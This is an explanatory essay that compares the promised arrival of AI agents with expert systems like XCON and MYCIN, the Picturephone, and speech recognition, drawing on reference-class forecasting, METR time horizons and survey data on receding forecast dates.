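# Technologies That Were Always About to Arrive, and What They Say About AI Agents

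## What is being compared, and when has a technology arrived?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a goal from a person and uses software tools to carry out many steps toward it with little or no human help. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent opens files, runs programs, reads the results and keeps going until the job looks finished.

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives an example from Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving programme. Early in 2026 he wanted a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the request in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into, and delivered a finished program. Karpathy said this would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

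The promise made for agents is that, this year or next, a person will be able to give an agent a job as they would give it to a worker. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described AI that takes on work lasting hours, days or weeks and does it "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. He thought such AI could be one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. His estimate is for AI that also has other abilities, including being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so an agent that merely works like a competent employee might come sooner.

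Karpathy had already used nearly the same standard in October 2025, in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern", and he expected that to take about ten years. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before he heard this, and he attributed the disagreement to Karpathy's more demanding definition of the word. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder treated this as a reversal. It was one for programming, but Karpathy still wanted people to supply direction, judgement and oversight, some of which an employer expects from a good employee.

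People made similar promises about four older technologies. Expert systems were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules, so that a company could get the specialist's answers without consulting one. Speech interfaces let people operate a computer by talking to it. Virtual reality headsets show the wearer a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns, and their backers expected them to become an everyday medium for play and work. Self-driving cars carry passengers without a human driver. People repeatedly promised each of these within a few years, and each came late or in a smaller form than promised.

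Several writers have compared AI agents to these technologies. Timothy B. Lee (2025), in his January essay *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, likened the mood in AI to that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when he was excited to hear that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Karpathy, in the October interview, drew on his five years at Tesla to argue that a reliable product can come very long after an impressive demonstration. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), compared the sudden fame of AI agents to that of expert systems and argued that people mistake the pace of research, or of hype, for the far slower pace at which customers adopt a technology.

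### Forecasting from similar cases

Judging AI agents by what happened to self-driving cars means forecasting one technology from the record of another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo gave the standard illustration of this kind of forecasting in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that over-optimistic forecasts come from looking only at the plan in hand. Their main example, reprinted in a forum post called *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, was a failure of Kahneman's own.

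In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down privately how many months the team would need to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had started from nothing and to think of them at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of those teams had eventually given up, and that all the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years to finish. He thought the present team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

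The team dropped the subject and carried on. It finished about eight years later, although its middle estimate had been two. Kahneman later recalled in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then, and no school ever used the textbook.

The team's own estimate was an inside view, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. Its members extrapolated from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken. The expert's answer was an outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. The teams he remembered made up the reference class, the group of past cases that provides the starting point for a forecast about a new one. A forecaster can then adjust it for details of the new case. Kahneman compares this to guessing the height of a woman about whom one knows only that she lives in New York. The sensible guess is the average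 for the city, and one raises it on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

The expert, Seymour Fox, knew the record, yet he had written down an estimate as hopeful as everybody else's a few minutes before somebody asked him about it. Kahneman wrote that the neat fit of the eight years between seven and ten was "surely a fluke", and the survey behind that range was one man's memory. His claim for the outside view is more modest, and it depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If the class is properly chosen, he says, the forecast will land somewhere near the truth, and it may show that the inside view is not even close.

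### Three stages of arrival

Kahneman's team was forecasting a clear event, the delivery of a full draft to a ministry. Forecasts about a technology are often less clear, because people may say it has arrived when it has been demonstrated, when it is a dependable product, or when it is in wide use. In a demonstration, the technology works on an occasion its makers have chosen, under conditions they control. A dependable product is one that customers can buy and rely on for its stated purpose, in their own conditions. A technology is in wide use when a large share of the people or firms it was meant for use it routinely.

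The video telephone slowly went through all three. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, with booths connected to a matching exhibit at Disneyland in California. Most of the nearly 700 users who answered a survey after their call rated it highly, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*, and many said it added a personal touch to long-distance service. Public booths opened the same year in New York, Chicago and Washington, at $16 to $27 for three minutes, but attracted few callers.

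In July 1970 AT&T began offering an improved Picturephone for offices and homes in Pittsburgh. An advertisement quoted in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) announced that "Picturephone service is a reality in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania". This was true, since subscribers could have a set installed and call one another. But the product was rather poor, with a black-and-white picture about five inches square, poorly synchronized voice and image, and no long-distance service.

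The Picturephone did not come into wide use. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* gives the price as $160 a month plus a per-minute charge for calls, and reports that Chicago, a larger market, peaked at 453 sets in early 1973. AT&T gave up the project that year. The company had imagined a billion-dollar business from perhaps a million sets, or about $83 a month per set. If those round numbers are meaningful, the forecast assumed about half the price that AT&T charged.

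AT&T also once conceded that general use in homes would not come until the 1990s. A single postponement like this is common. A receding date is a forecast arrival date that keeps moving back about as fast as time passes, so the technology always stays the same few years away.

People did eventually take up video calls, on phones and laptops they had bought for other reasons. By 2020, Young reported, a historian could describe FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as easily accessible. AT&T was right in 1970 that it had a working service to sell, but wrong by decades about when most people would make video calls. Invention & Technology's article, written after 2000, made the opposite mistake. It correctly described the failures of the Picturephone, a colour successor in 1992 and a wireless one in 2000, but wrongly concluded that live video calling was "a niche product at best" and that most people simply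 did not want to be seen.

The reason the Picturephone failed is still debatable. In *Anatomy of a failure*, A. Michael Noll argued that neither technology nor cost had much to do with it. He thought the service added little to an ordinary telephone call and may have made the call worse for some users. The later popularity of video calls is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view. People evidently saw some value in seeing the other person once the camera came with a device they already owned and the people they called had one too. Noll may still be right about 1970, when seeing the other person had to be worth $160 a month and there was hardly anybody to call.

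### Between the demonstration and the product

The Picturephone stalled on the way to wide use. Other technologies stall earlier, between the demonstration and the dependable product, and engineers often measure that distance in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so going from 90% success to 99% adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another. Much of the work lies in handling unusual situations that are individually rare but together frequent, and that come up only in real use. Whoever stages a demonstration can avoid them by choosing the route or the question. Kahneman's team was delayed in a similar way, by divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each was too unlikely to put in the plan, but it was likely that something of the kind would happen.

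Human backup can also make a system look more finished than it is. When an apparently autonomous system gets stuck, people step in, often remotely. This may not matter to a robotaxi passenger who still reaches the right address, but it should matter a good deal to an investor counting on saving the driver's wages, and to anyone forecasting the technology's effect on jobs.

AI agents have a measure of progress that the older technologies lacked, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The evaluators estimate how long a human expert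 needs for each task, let the model try them all, fit a curve for its chance of success against the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. They can do the same for 80%. Karpathy's dashboard would count as a weekend's work on this scale, although the agent spent half an hour on it.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But equal multiples on this scale are not equal amounts of progress. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes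 to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The time horizon also requires only a 50% success rate, which is short of the 90% needed for a first nine, and few people would call a worker with that record dependable.

Most of these measurements come from checkable tasks, whose results can be tested quickly and easily, such as writing code that must pass tests. Models have improved fastest on these tasks, partly because developers can tell which attempts succeeded and reward them in training. METR's latest round also included work that is harder to score. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of an employee's work is more like this design exercise than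 like a checkable task.

Whether the history of expert systems, speech interfaces, virtual reality and self-driving cars should worry anyone counting on agents depends on why those technologies were late, where each got stuck, and whether agents, as of December 2026, face the same obstacles. The comparison is also difficult because these four were chosen for being late, whereas Fox recalled as many curriculum teams as he could, including those that had finished and those that had given up. That leaves open how much the record of the four technologies should count.

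## Why did expert systems not replace the experts?

An expert system consists of if-then rules, a store of facts about the case at hand, and a program called an interpreter that works out which rules apply. The specialist's knowledge is all in the rules, so programmers can use the same interpreter for medicine and machinery.

The interpreter compares the conditions of the rules with the stored facts, chooses a rule whose conditions all hold, and carries out that rule's action, which usually adds or changes a fact. The new facts may satisfy the conditions of other rules, so the interpreter repeats this cycle until no rule applies.

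Three rules are enough to show this. They simplify rules in *R1* (McDermott, 1980), which describes a program McDermott wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, to check and complete customers' orders. In these orders, a "slave" tape drive works only when attached to a "master", and masters and disk drives connect to the computer through a drive adaptor.

1. If there are more than seven slaves for each master, add a part that turns one slave into a master.
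2. If there are more than eight disk drives and masters for each drive adaptor, add a drive adaptor.
3. If there are more than three adaptors of all kinds, add an extra cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders seven disk drives, one master, eight slaves, one drive adaptor and two adaptors for other equipment. Eight slaves are too many for one master, so the first rule replaces one slave with a second master. The seven disk drives and two masters now make nine devices on a drive adaptor that can take eight, so the second rule adds another drive adaptor. That makes four adaptors in all, so the third rule adds a cabinet. With one slave fewer, none of these rules would have applied. No programmer had to foresee that an eighth slave can require another cabinet, because the interpreter reaches that result by chaining the rules.

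One attraction of expert systems was that somebody who learned a new fact about tape drives could add a rule without redesigning the program. McDermott concluded in 1980 that extending such a system was quite easy.

### MYCIN's blind test

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. They wrote rules for bacteria in the blood first and for meningitis later. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979 and compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of doctors.

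A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten patients whose cases had been hard to diagnose. MYCIN received a written summary of each case up to the start of treatment. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

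| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most evaluators | Cases (of 10) where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5% to 62.5%, average 55.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
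| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten patients is a small sample. Scores were low overall, and specialists rejected nearly half of what other specialists had prescribed, which makes it hard to define the right answer for a machine. The safest reading is that MYCIN did about as well as an expert on difficult cases that somebody else had already examined and written up.

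MYCIN never went into routine use on patients. Three years before the blind test, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as working only in a research setting and asked for more evidence of its reliability before routine use. The test supplied some of that evidence. Yu and colleagues then listed the questions that remained: whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost and what its legal status would be. A trial on paper could not settle any of these. It also left out the work of entering the patient's data, which a hospital doctor would have had to do before getting any advice. MYCIN therefore remained a demonstration, although it was tested more rigorously than most.

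### XCON and the cost of changing rules

McDermott's program got much further. Digital let customers choose from about 420 components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked that each order was complete and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled it. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional software. McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try a rule-based program, which he called R1 and Digital later called XCON.

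In April 1979, John McDermott demonstrated R1, an expert system for configuring computer orders. It had about 250 rules, enough for simple orders, and he recalls in *R1: The Formative Years* that he guessed it already had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, and he was surprised to find that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

Digital then tested the program on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. XCON made 12 mistakes, most of them in finer details than the human editors dealt with, and McDermott corrected them all. People at Digital expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December 1980, the staff supervising it filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders.

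The reported problems fell into five roughly equal groups, and two of them, typing errors in the order and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not the program's fault. The other three were wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules, which suggests that XCON failed on something like 24% of orders. That is about the same as the earlier rate of 12 mistakes in 50 orders, even though McDermott had fixed those 12. Part of the reason is that orders had become more complicated. McDermott's explanation was that the program had been run on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Each correction dealt with a case that had already come up, and new customers kept sending different ones.

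XCON became a dependable product. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, which is between one and two nines of reliability, and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The technical editor for the first computer it configured stayed on as its "supervisor", checking its diagrams before the technicians used them.

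The saving required a growing amount of maintenance. The version that Digital tested had taken less than one person-year to build, but Digital set up a group of 12 people to maintain it, some of whom collected component data or changed how other departments used the program. A rewrite had cut the program to about 500 rules, but it was back to 850 by the end of 1980. Only about 100 of the additional rules filled gaps in the program's knowledge, and the rest met new demands. For example, a factory manager complained that XCON always added the missing parts to incomplete orders. The complaint shocked McDermott, because adding those parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON. But the factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

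In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit described his experience of AI at Digital when XCON had reached 2,500 rules. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital struggled to find people who could do it and ended up training its own with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or some 12 every working day. They still found XCON's performance satisfactory, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language meant to make changes easier.

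As McDermott had said, adding a rule was easy, but it was hard to predict what it would do among thousands of others. When several rules fit the facts, XCON's interpreter chose the more specialised one, so a rule added for one kind of order could displace an older rule in orders the programmer had not considered. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* (1987) lists similar problems as common in large rule-based programs: rules applied when they should not have, or in the wrong order, and the program's behaviour was awkward to change.

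Upkeep at Digital probably cost much less than the system saved. If each of the 3,100 changes took a specialist a full week, the work would come to about 62 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, that is roughly $6 million, about a quarter of the estimated saving. Both the week per change and the $100,000 are guesses, and probably high ones for the 1980s.

The savings from a system like XCON depend on how many orders a company processes, but the upkeep depends on how many products it sells and how often they change. A company with as varied a catalogue as Digital's but a tenth of the orders might have saved $2.5 million and paid the same $6 million for upkeep. XCON was the most famous expert system success, but it seems to have been a poor guide to what an ordinary company could expect.

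Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some AT&T telephone equipment changed almost as quickly as Digital's products. They added that the programmers could not choose when to update the program, since a program that cannot handle a new product is of little use on the day that product goes on sale.

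### The promises of the 1980s

Polit dates the excitement to around 1982, when XCON's success put AI in the popular press and other companies began to want expert systems. Brooks remembers the promise that companies could capture everything experts knew and lay off their workers. Its best-known champion was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who co-wrote a 1988 book called *The Rise of the Expert Company*. An investment analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the most hyped vendor had Feigenbaum's support and raised a lot of money but did little about the technical problems.

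Japan's government made the largest promise in 1982, when it began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer with AI at its core. The United States responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative. Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the AI work in both programmes ran into the same problems as expert systems and could not cope with new situations. When the Japanese project ended in 1992, its researchers had built working parallel computers for logic programs but had not achieved the general abilities it aimed for.

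Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that the commercial market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. As late as May 1987, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described their own program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation.

Expert systems were probably more successful than gloomy accounts suggest. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. But publications favour successes, and many of the working systems were modest. When d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British companies, they found the systems there relatively simple in form and scope.

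By the end of the 1980s, money and enthusiasm had drained out of the field, a slump that researchers call an AI winter. Drew McDermott, not the McDermott who wrote XCON, had warned of one in 1984, predicting that after funding collapsed everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

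### Getting the rules out of the experts

One technical cause of the disappointment was the difficulty of turning what experts know into rules, which engineers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Much of what Digital's technical editors knew was not written down. McDermott found that they could reliably describe the main stages of the job, but that the details came out only when they saw the program make a mistake. An expert would object to a diagram, explain what was wrong with it, and in doing so mention several related facts for the first time.

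The experts did not know how much they were leaving out. They swore they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and he later replaced the procedures with rules. This also explains why his forecast at the April demonstration was so far off. He used the mistakes he had seen to estimate how much was missing, and he could not count mistakes that had yet to appear.

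The other cause was brittleness, a system's tendency to fail abruptly when a case falls outside its rules. Mitchell traces it to the common sense that experts use without noticing and so never mention. Early versions of XCON, for example, laid out cabinets in a straight line as if every room were endlessly long, a mistake a technician would know to avoid without being told. As a result, they could not work out the exact length of some cables.

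A human expert will often notice that a case is strange and ask for help. An expert system does this only if someone has written a rule for it, and most of the cases that cause trouble are ones nobody thought of. MYCIN's makers rightly said that it would never forget a rare disease they had added, but the same design gave it no way to detect that a patient might have a disease they had left out.

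### Why companies dropped systems that worked

Gill used a catalogue compiled in 1987 to trace what had happened to the first wave of commercial expert systems, following up a large subset of its entries by telephone. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. He found that many systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they missed their technical or economic targets.

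*Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) describes a bank that built a system to advise on mortgage lending, tested it and demonstrated it successfully. It then became clear that the system would be most useful to branch staff. The bank would have had to move its mortgage processing from 6 regional centres to 16,000 branches and redeploy many of the people in the centres, so it quietly shelved the system.

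Gill's finding is good evidence against the simple explanation that expert systems failed because they did not work. It is weaker evidence that the technology played no part, because two of his organisational reasons have a technical side. A company can keep using an ordinary payroll program for years after its developers leave, but an expert system whose rules need constant revision soon goes out of date once the people who understand them are gone. A manager may therefore remember a staffing problem that arose partly because the rules were hard to write and change. The bank is a clearer example of an organisational obstacle, since its system seems to have had nothing wrong with it. Technologies that stalled for different technical reasons also met such obstacles.

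### What survived under other names

The technique did not disappear. In 1993, AT&T had a configurator that did the same kind of job as XCON. Preparing specifications for one product by hand had taken 7 to 14 days, but the program could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button. Product configurators later became a routine part of business software. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes an aluminium finisher in Michigan whose configurator produced the manufacturing instructions as each order came in. Without it, the company would have needed 30,000 to 40,000 separate database files for its product line. The article presents this as a way to manage orders and does not mention replacing experts.

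Law suited the method too, because legislators had already written down much of what the systems needed as rules. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes how researchers encoded a large part of the British Nationality Act of 1981 in an early rule-based system. Banks and insurers now use business-rule software to apply their lending and claims policies, and tax programs ask questions and apply the tax code to the answers. Tax rules change every year, so the programs need a lot of upkeep, but the publisher can spread the cost over millions of customers. People with complicated finances still tend to hire an accountant.

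## Why did talking to computers take so long to become ordinary?

A speech interface first has to turn sound into words. In 1952, engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, built a machine that recognised spoken digits if the speaker paused between them and someone had adjusted the machine to that speaker's voice. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for a much larger effort from 1971 to 1976. Its best-known result was Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon University system that recognised sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Harpy's builders specified how people pronounce each word and which sentences were allowed, and the program searched for the allowed sentence that best matched the recording.

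Like XCON, Harpy relied on knowledge that people had entered by hand, and it could not recognise a sentence its builders had not allowed for. In the 1970s researchers at IBM and elsewhere began to replace this knowledge with statistics. Their recognisers had two parts. An acoustic model, usually a hidden Markov model, estimated how likely a string of words was to produce the recorded sounds. A language model estimated how likely people were to say that string, usually from counts of how often each short run of words, or n-gram, occurred in a large collection of text. The recogniser chose the string for which the product of the two probabilities was highest. For example, "two tickets" and "to tickets" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot separate them, but the recogniser chooses "two tickets" because it is much more common in text.

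Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech recognition, told a workshop in 1985, "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up." *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) repeats the line. The joke had a serious point, because the makers of expert systems had to coax rules out of specialists, whereas developers could improve a statistical recogniser by giving it more recordings and text.

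The method eventually led to products people could buy. Early dictation programs made users pause after every word. In April 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program to take dictation at a natural, continuous pace, and IBM followed with ViaVoice in June.

### Why 95% of the words was not enough

Researchers judge a speech recogniser mainly by its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If somebody says "please send the report to Dan by noon" and the program types "send a report to Dan by the noon", it has left out "please", replaced "the" with "a" and added "the" before "noon". That makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5%. Every word has the same weight, so typing "June" instead of "noon" would count as only one error, although it would probably matter more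 to Dan than the other three.

A speech recogniser with a low word error rate can still make a mistake in most sentences. If it gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it will get every word of a 20-word sentence right about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20). At 91% accuracy the figure is 15%, and at 99% it is 82%. The same multiplication applies to the steps of an AI agent's task. Real recognition errors tend to cluster, because one wrong word makes the language model more likely to get the next one wrong, so the share of perfect sentences is somewhat higher. But anyone dictating a page at 95% accuracy still has to find and fix about one word in 20.

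In Route Fifty's *Speech translations ring true—almost* (2000), a reviewer got 91% accuracy from the dictation program NaturallySpeaking, their best result ever at that stage of training, but judged it not quite good enough for everyday use. A fast typist would probably lose more time correcting about one word in ten than dictation saved.

In 1999, Karat and colleagues at IBM measured how much speed dictation lost to correcting errors. Their participants were native English speakers who typed well. Each trained one of three dictation products to recognise their voice, then copied passages from a novel and composed replies to questions. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, the fastest speakers dictated 107 words a minute but produced only about 25 once they had corrected the errors. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*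 (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) gives the averages as 13.6 words a minute for copying by voice and 7.8 for composing, against 32.5 with a keyboard and mouse.

Producing a finished word takes the time to say it plus the error rate multiplied by the time to fix an error. At 107 words a minute, a word takes 0.56 seconds to say. At 25 finished words a minute, it takes 2.4 seconds in all, so the fastest speakers spent about 1.8 seconds per word, or roughly three-quarters of their time, on corrections. *Usage, performance, and satisfaction outcomes for experienced users of automatic speech recognition* (Koester, 2004) reviews other tests in which people with about 20 hours of practice reached similar speeds at 94% accuracy. If Karat's fastest speakers were equally accurate, each error took them about 30 seconds to fix, and they would have matched the typists' speed with an error rate of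 about 4% instead of 6%.

Fixing one word took thirty seconds partly because people often made corrections by voice, and the program could mishear those too. Errors were also harder to notice. Typists usually know when they have hit the wrong key, but people dictating often don't notice that the program has misheard them, so they have to watch the screen or proofread afterwards. In another IBM study, also from 1999, people who could use a keyboard and mouse made corrections three times as fast as people who could use only their voices.

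This arithmetic may explain why steady progress in the laboratory made so little difference to ordinary users. Cutting the error rate from 12% to 6% was a large technical achievement, but a good typist was still better off typing. Beginners were worse off because they dictated at 13.6 words a minute, less than half their typing speed, and needed many hours of practice before dictation began to look competitive. Ruan and colleagues mention a study that followed eight new users of speech recognition for six months, by which time seven had given up.

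Dictation did suit people for whom typing was slow or painful. Koester visited 24 people with physical disabilities who had used speech recognition for at least six months. They chose it mainly because it caused less pain and fatigue than the alternatives. On average, those who could also type entered text no faster by voice, and about half of the people who had a choice used speech for a quarter of their computer tasks or less. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 94%, and speed from 3 to 32 words a minute. The study probably overstates how well the software worked, since it left out anyone who had already stopped using it. Even so, dictation had become a dependable product by the early 2000s, though only for a fairly small group of people.

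### Forecasts that moved back faster than time passed

Speech researchers' forecasts over this period are unusually well documented. In 1997 Moore asked everybody at a leading workshop on speech recognition to write down the year in which each of twelve possible events would happen, or "never". He has repeated the survey every six years, adding new events but keeping the original twelve. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the results of all five surveys. The table gives the median answer for five of the events and for the twelve together.

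| Event | 1997 survey | 2003 survey | 2009 survey | 2015 survey | 2021 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking a flight by talking to a machine on the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
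| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| All twelve original events | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

In 1997, the researchers' overall median estimate was that these events were 13 years away. In 2009 it was 19 years, so the predicted date had moved 18 years later in only twelve years. They thought dictation on most new PCs was three years away in 1997 and seven years away in 2003. There is probably no better direct measurement of a predicted date receding faster than time passes.

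Moore noticed that the most common answers in both the 1997 and 2003 surveys were dates about ten years away, and he suspected that people put most hard problems at a fixed distance in the future. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would be for another 25. The 1997 results were so gloomy that people at the workshop agreed not to publish them, fearing the effect on funding agencies, and the results did not appear in print until eight years later.

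Some predicted dates for speech technology slipped for reasons other than technical difficulty. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports that 5% of survey respondents in 1997 thought booking flights by voice would never become the norm, and 41% thought so in 2015. Speech recognition had improved in the meantime, but so had booking on websites, which respondents said people found easier. Many respondents said more generally that speech technology might become available for a task and go unused because something else did the job better or more privately.

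The surveys also have weaknesses. Different people answered each time, only 21 in 2021 compared with 127 in 2009, and a few evidently did not take the questions seriously. The events in the surveys also mix different stages of arrival, such as PCs having dictation and people using it. At the 1997 workshop, many people were sure that most PCs would have dictation but wondered how many owners would choose to use it.

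The trend changed after 2009. The median date for the twelve events moved three years earlier in the 2015 survey, and the share of "never" answers fell from 28% in 2009 to 2% in 2021. Moore and Marxer call this a dramatic increase in optimism, which fairly describes views on whether the events would happen. Researchers' views on when they would happen changed less. In 2021 the median was still nine years away, only a year closer than in 2015.

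### A new method

In 2003 Moore also asked when most speech recognisers would completely abandon the two statistical techniques they then depended on. For n-gram language models, the median answer was 2100, and 47% said never. For hidden Markov models it was 2040, and 41% said never. By 2021 the medians were 2030 for n-gram models and 2025 for hidden Markov models, and nobody said never. So researchers had been fairly sceptical about when speech technology would succeed, and many had also assumed it would have to do so with roughly the methods they already used.

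Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, replaced the older methods. Developers first used these networks for part of the acoustic model, and later trained single networks to go more or less directly from sound to text. Machines using the older methods still made 10 to 100 times as many errors as people on most tasks, according to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010). *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) attributes the following decade's progress to very large sets of transcribed recordings, faster graphics processors and better learning algorithms. Error rates fell steadily through the decade, and by its end machines had beaten professional transcribers on two of the most common benchmarks.

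With the new recognisers, dictation beat typing on a phone. Ruan and colleagues asked 48 university students, half of them native speakers of American English and half of Mandarin, to enter short phrases on an iPhone by voice and with the touch keyboard. The recogniser was a deep learning system from the Chinese company Baidu. English speakers averaged 153 words a minute by voice and 52 on the keyboard, and Mandarin speakers averaged 123 and 43. The participants spent only 8.5% of their speech-entry time correcting errors, mostly with the keyboard. The finished English text had slightly more errors when dictated (0.55%) than when typed (0.35%).

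These conditions favoured speech. The students sat in a quiet room and copied phrases, without having to think about what to say. Two of the researchers also worked for Baidu when they planned and ran the study. The phone typists were faster than the desktop typists of 1999, which suggests that the short phrases were easier to enter and that the speeds from the two studies are not strictly comparable. When Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) repeated the comparison with people composing their own text, speech was still faster than typing, but by a smaller margin. The advantage therefore seems real, though a threefold gain is close to the most that anyone should expect.

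At about the same time, companies began to claim that their recognisers matched people. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system got roughly 6% of words wrong on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers, and in 2017 it reported about 5%. The results were genuine but covered only one kind of recording. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested recognisers from five large American companies, including Microsoft, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Researchers who answered Moore's survey in 2021 knew about the companies' claims, but their median date for matching an average human transcriber was still 2030.

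That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence at the time. A product can have an excellent average score on a benchmark and still work poorly for a large group of customers. Digital's 50 test orders had similarly missed most of what customers would later send to XCON. The systems in these tests are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products.

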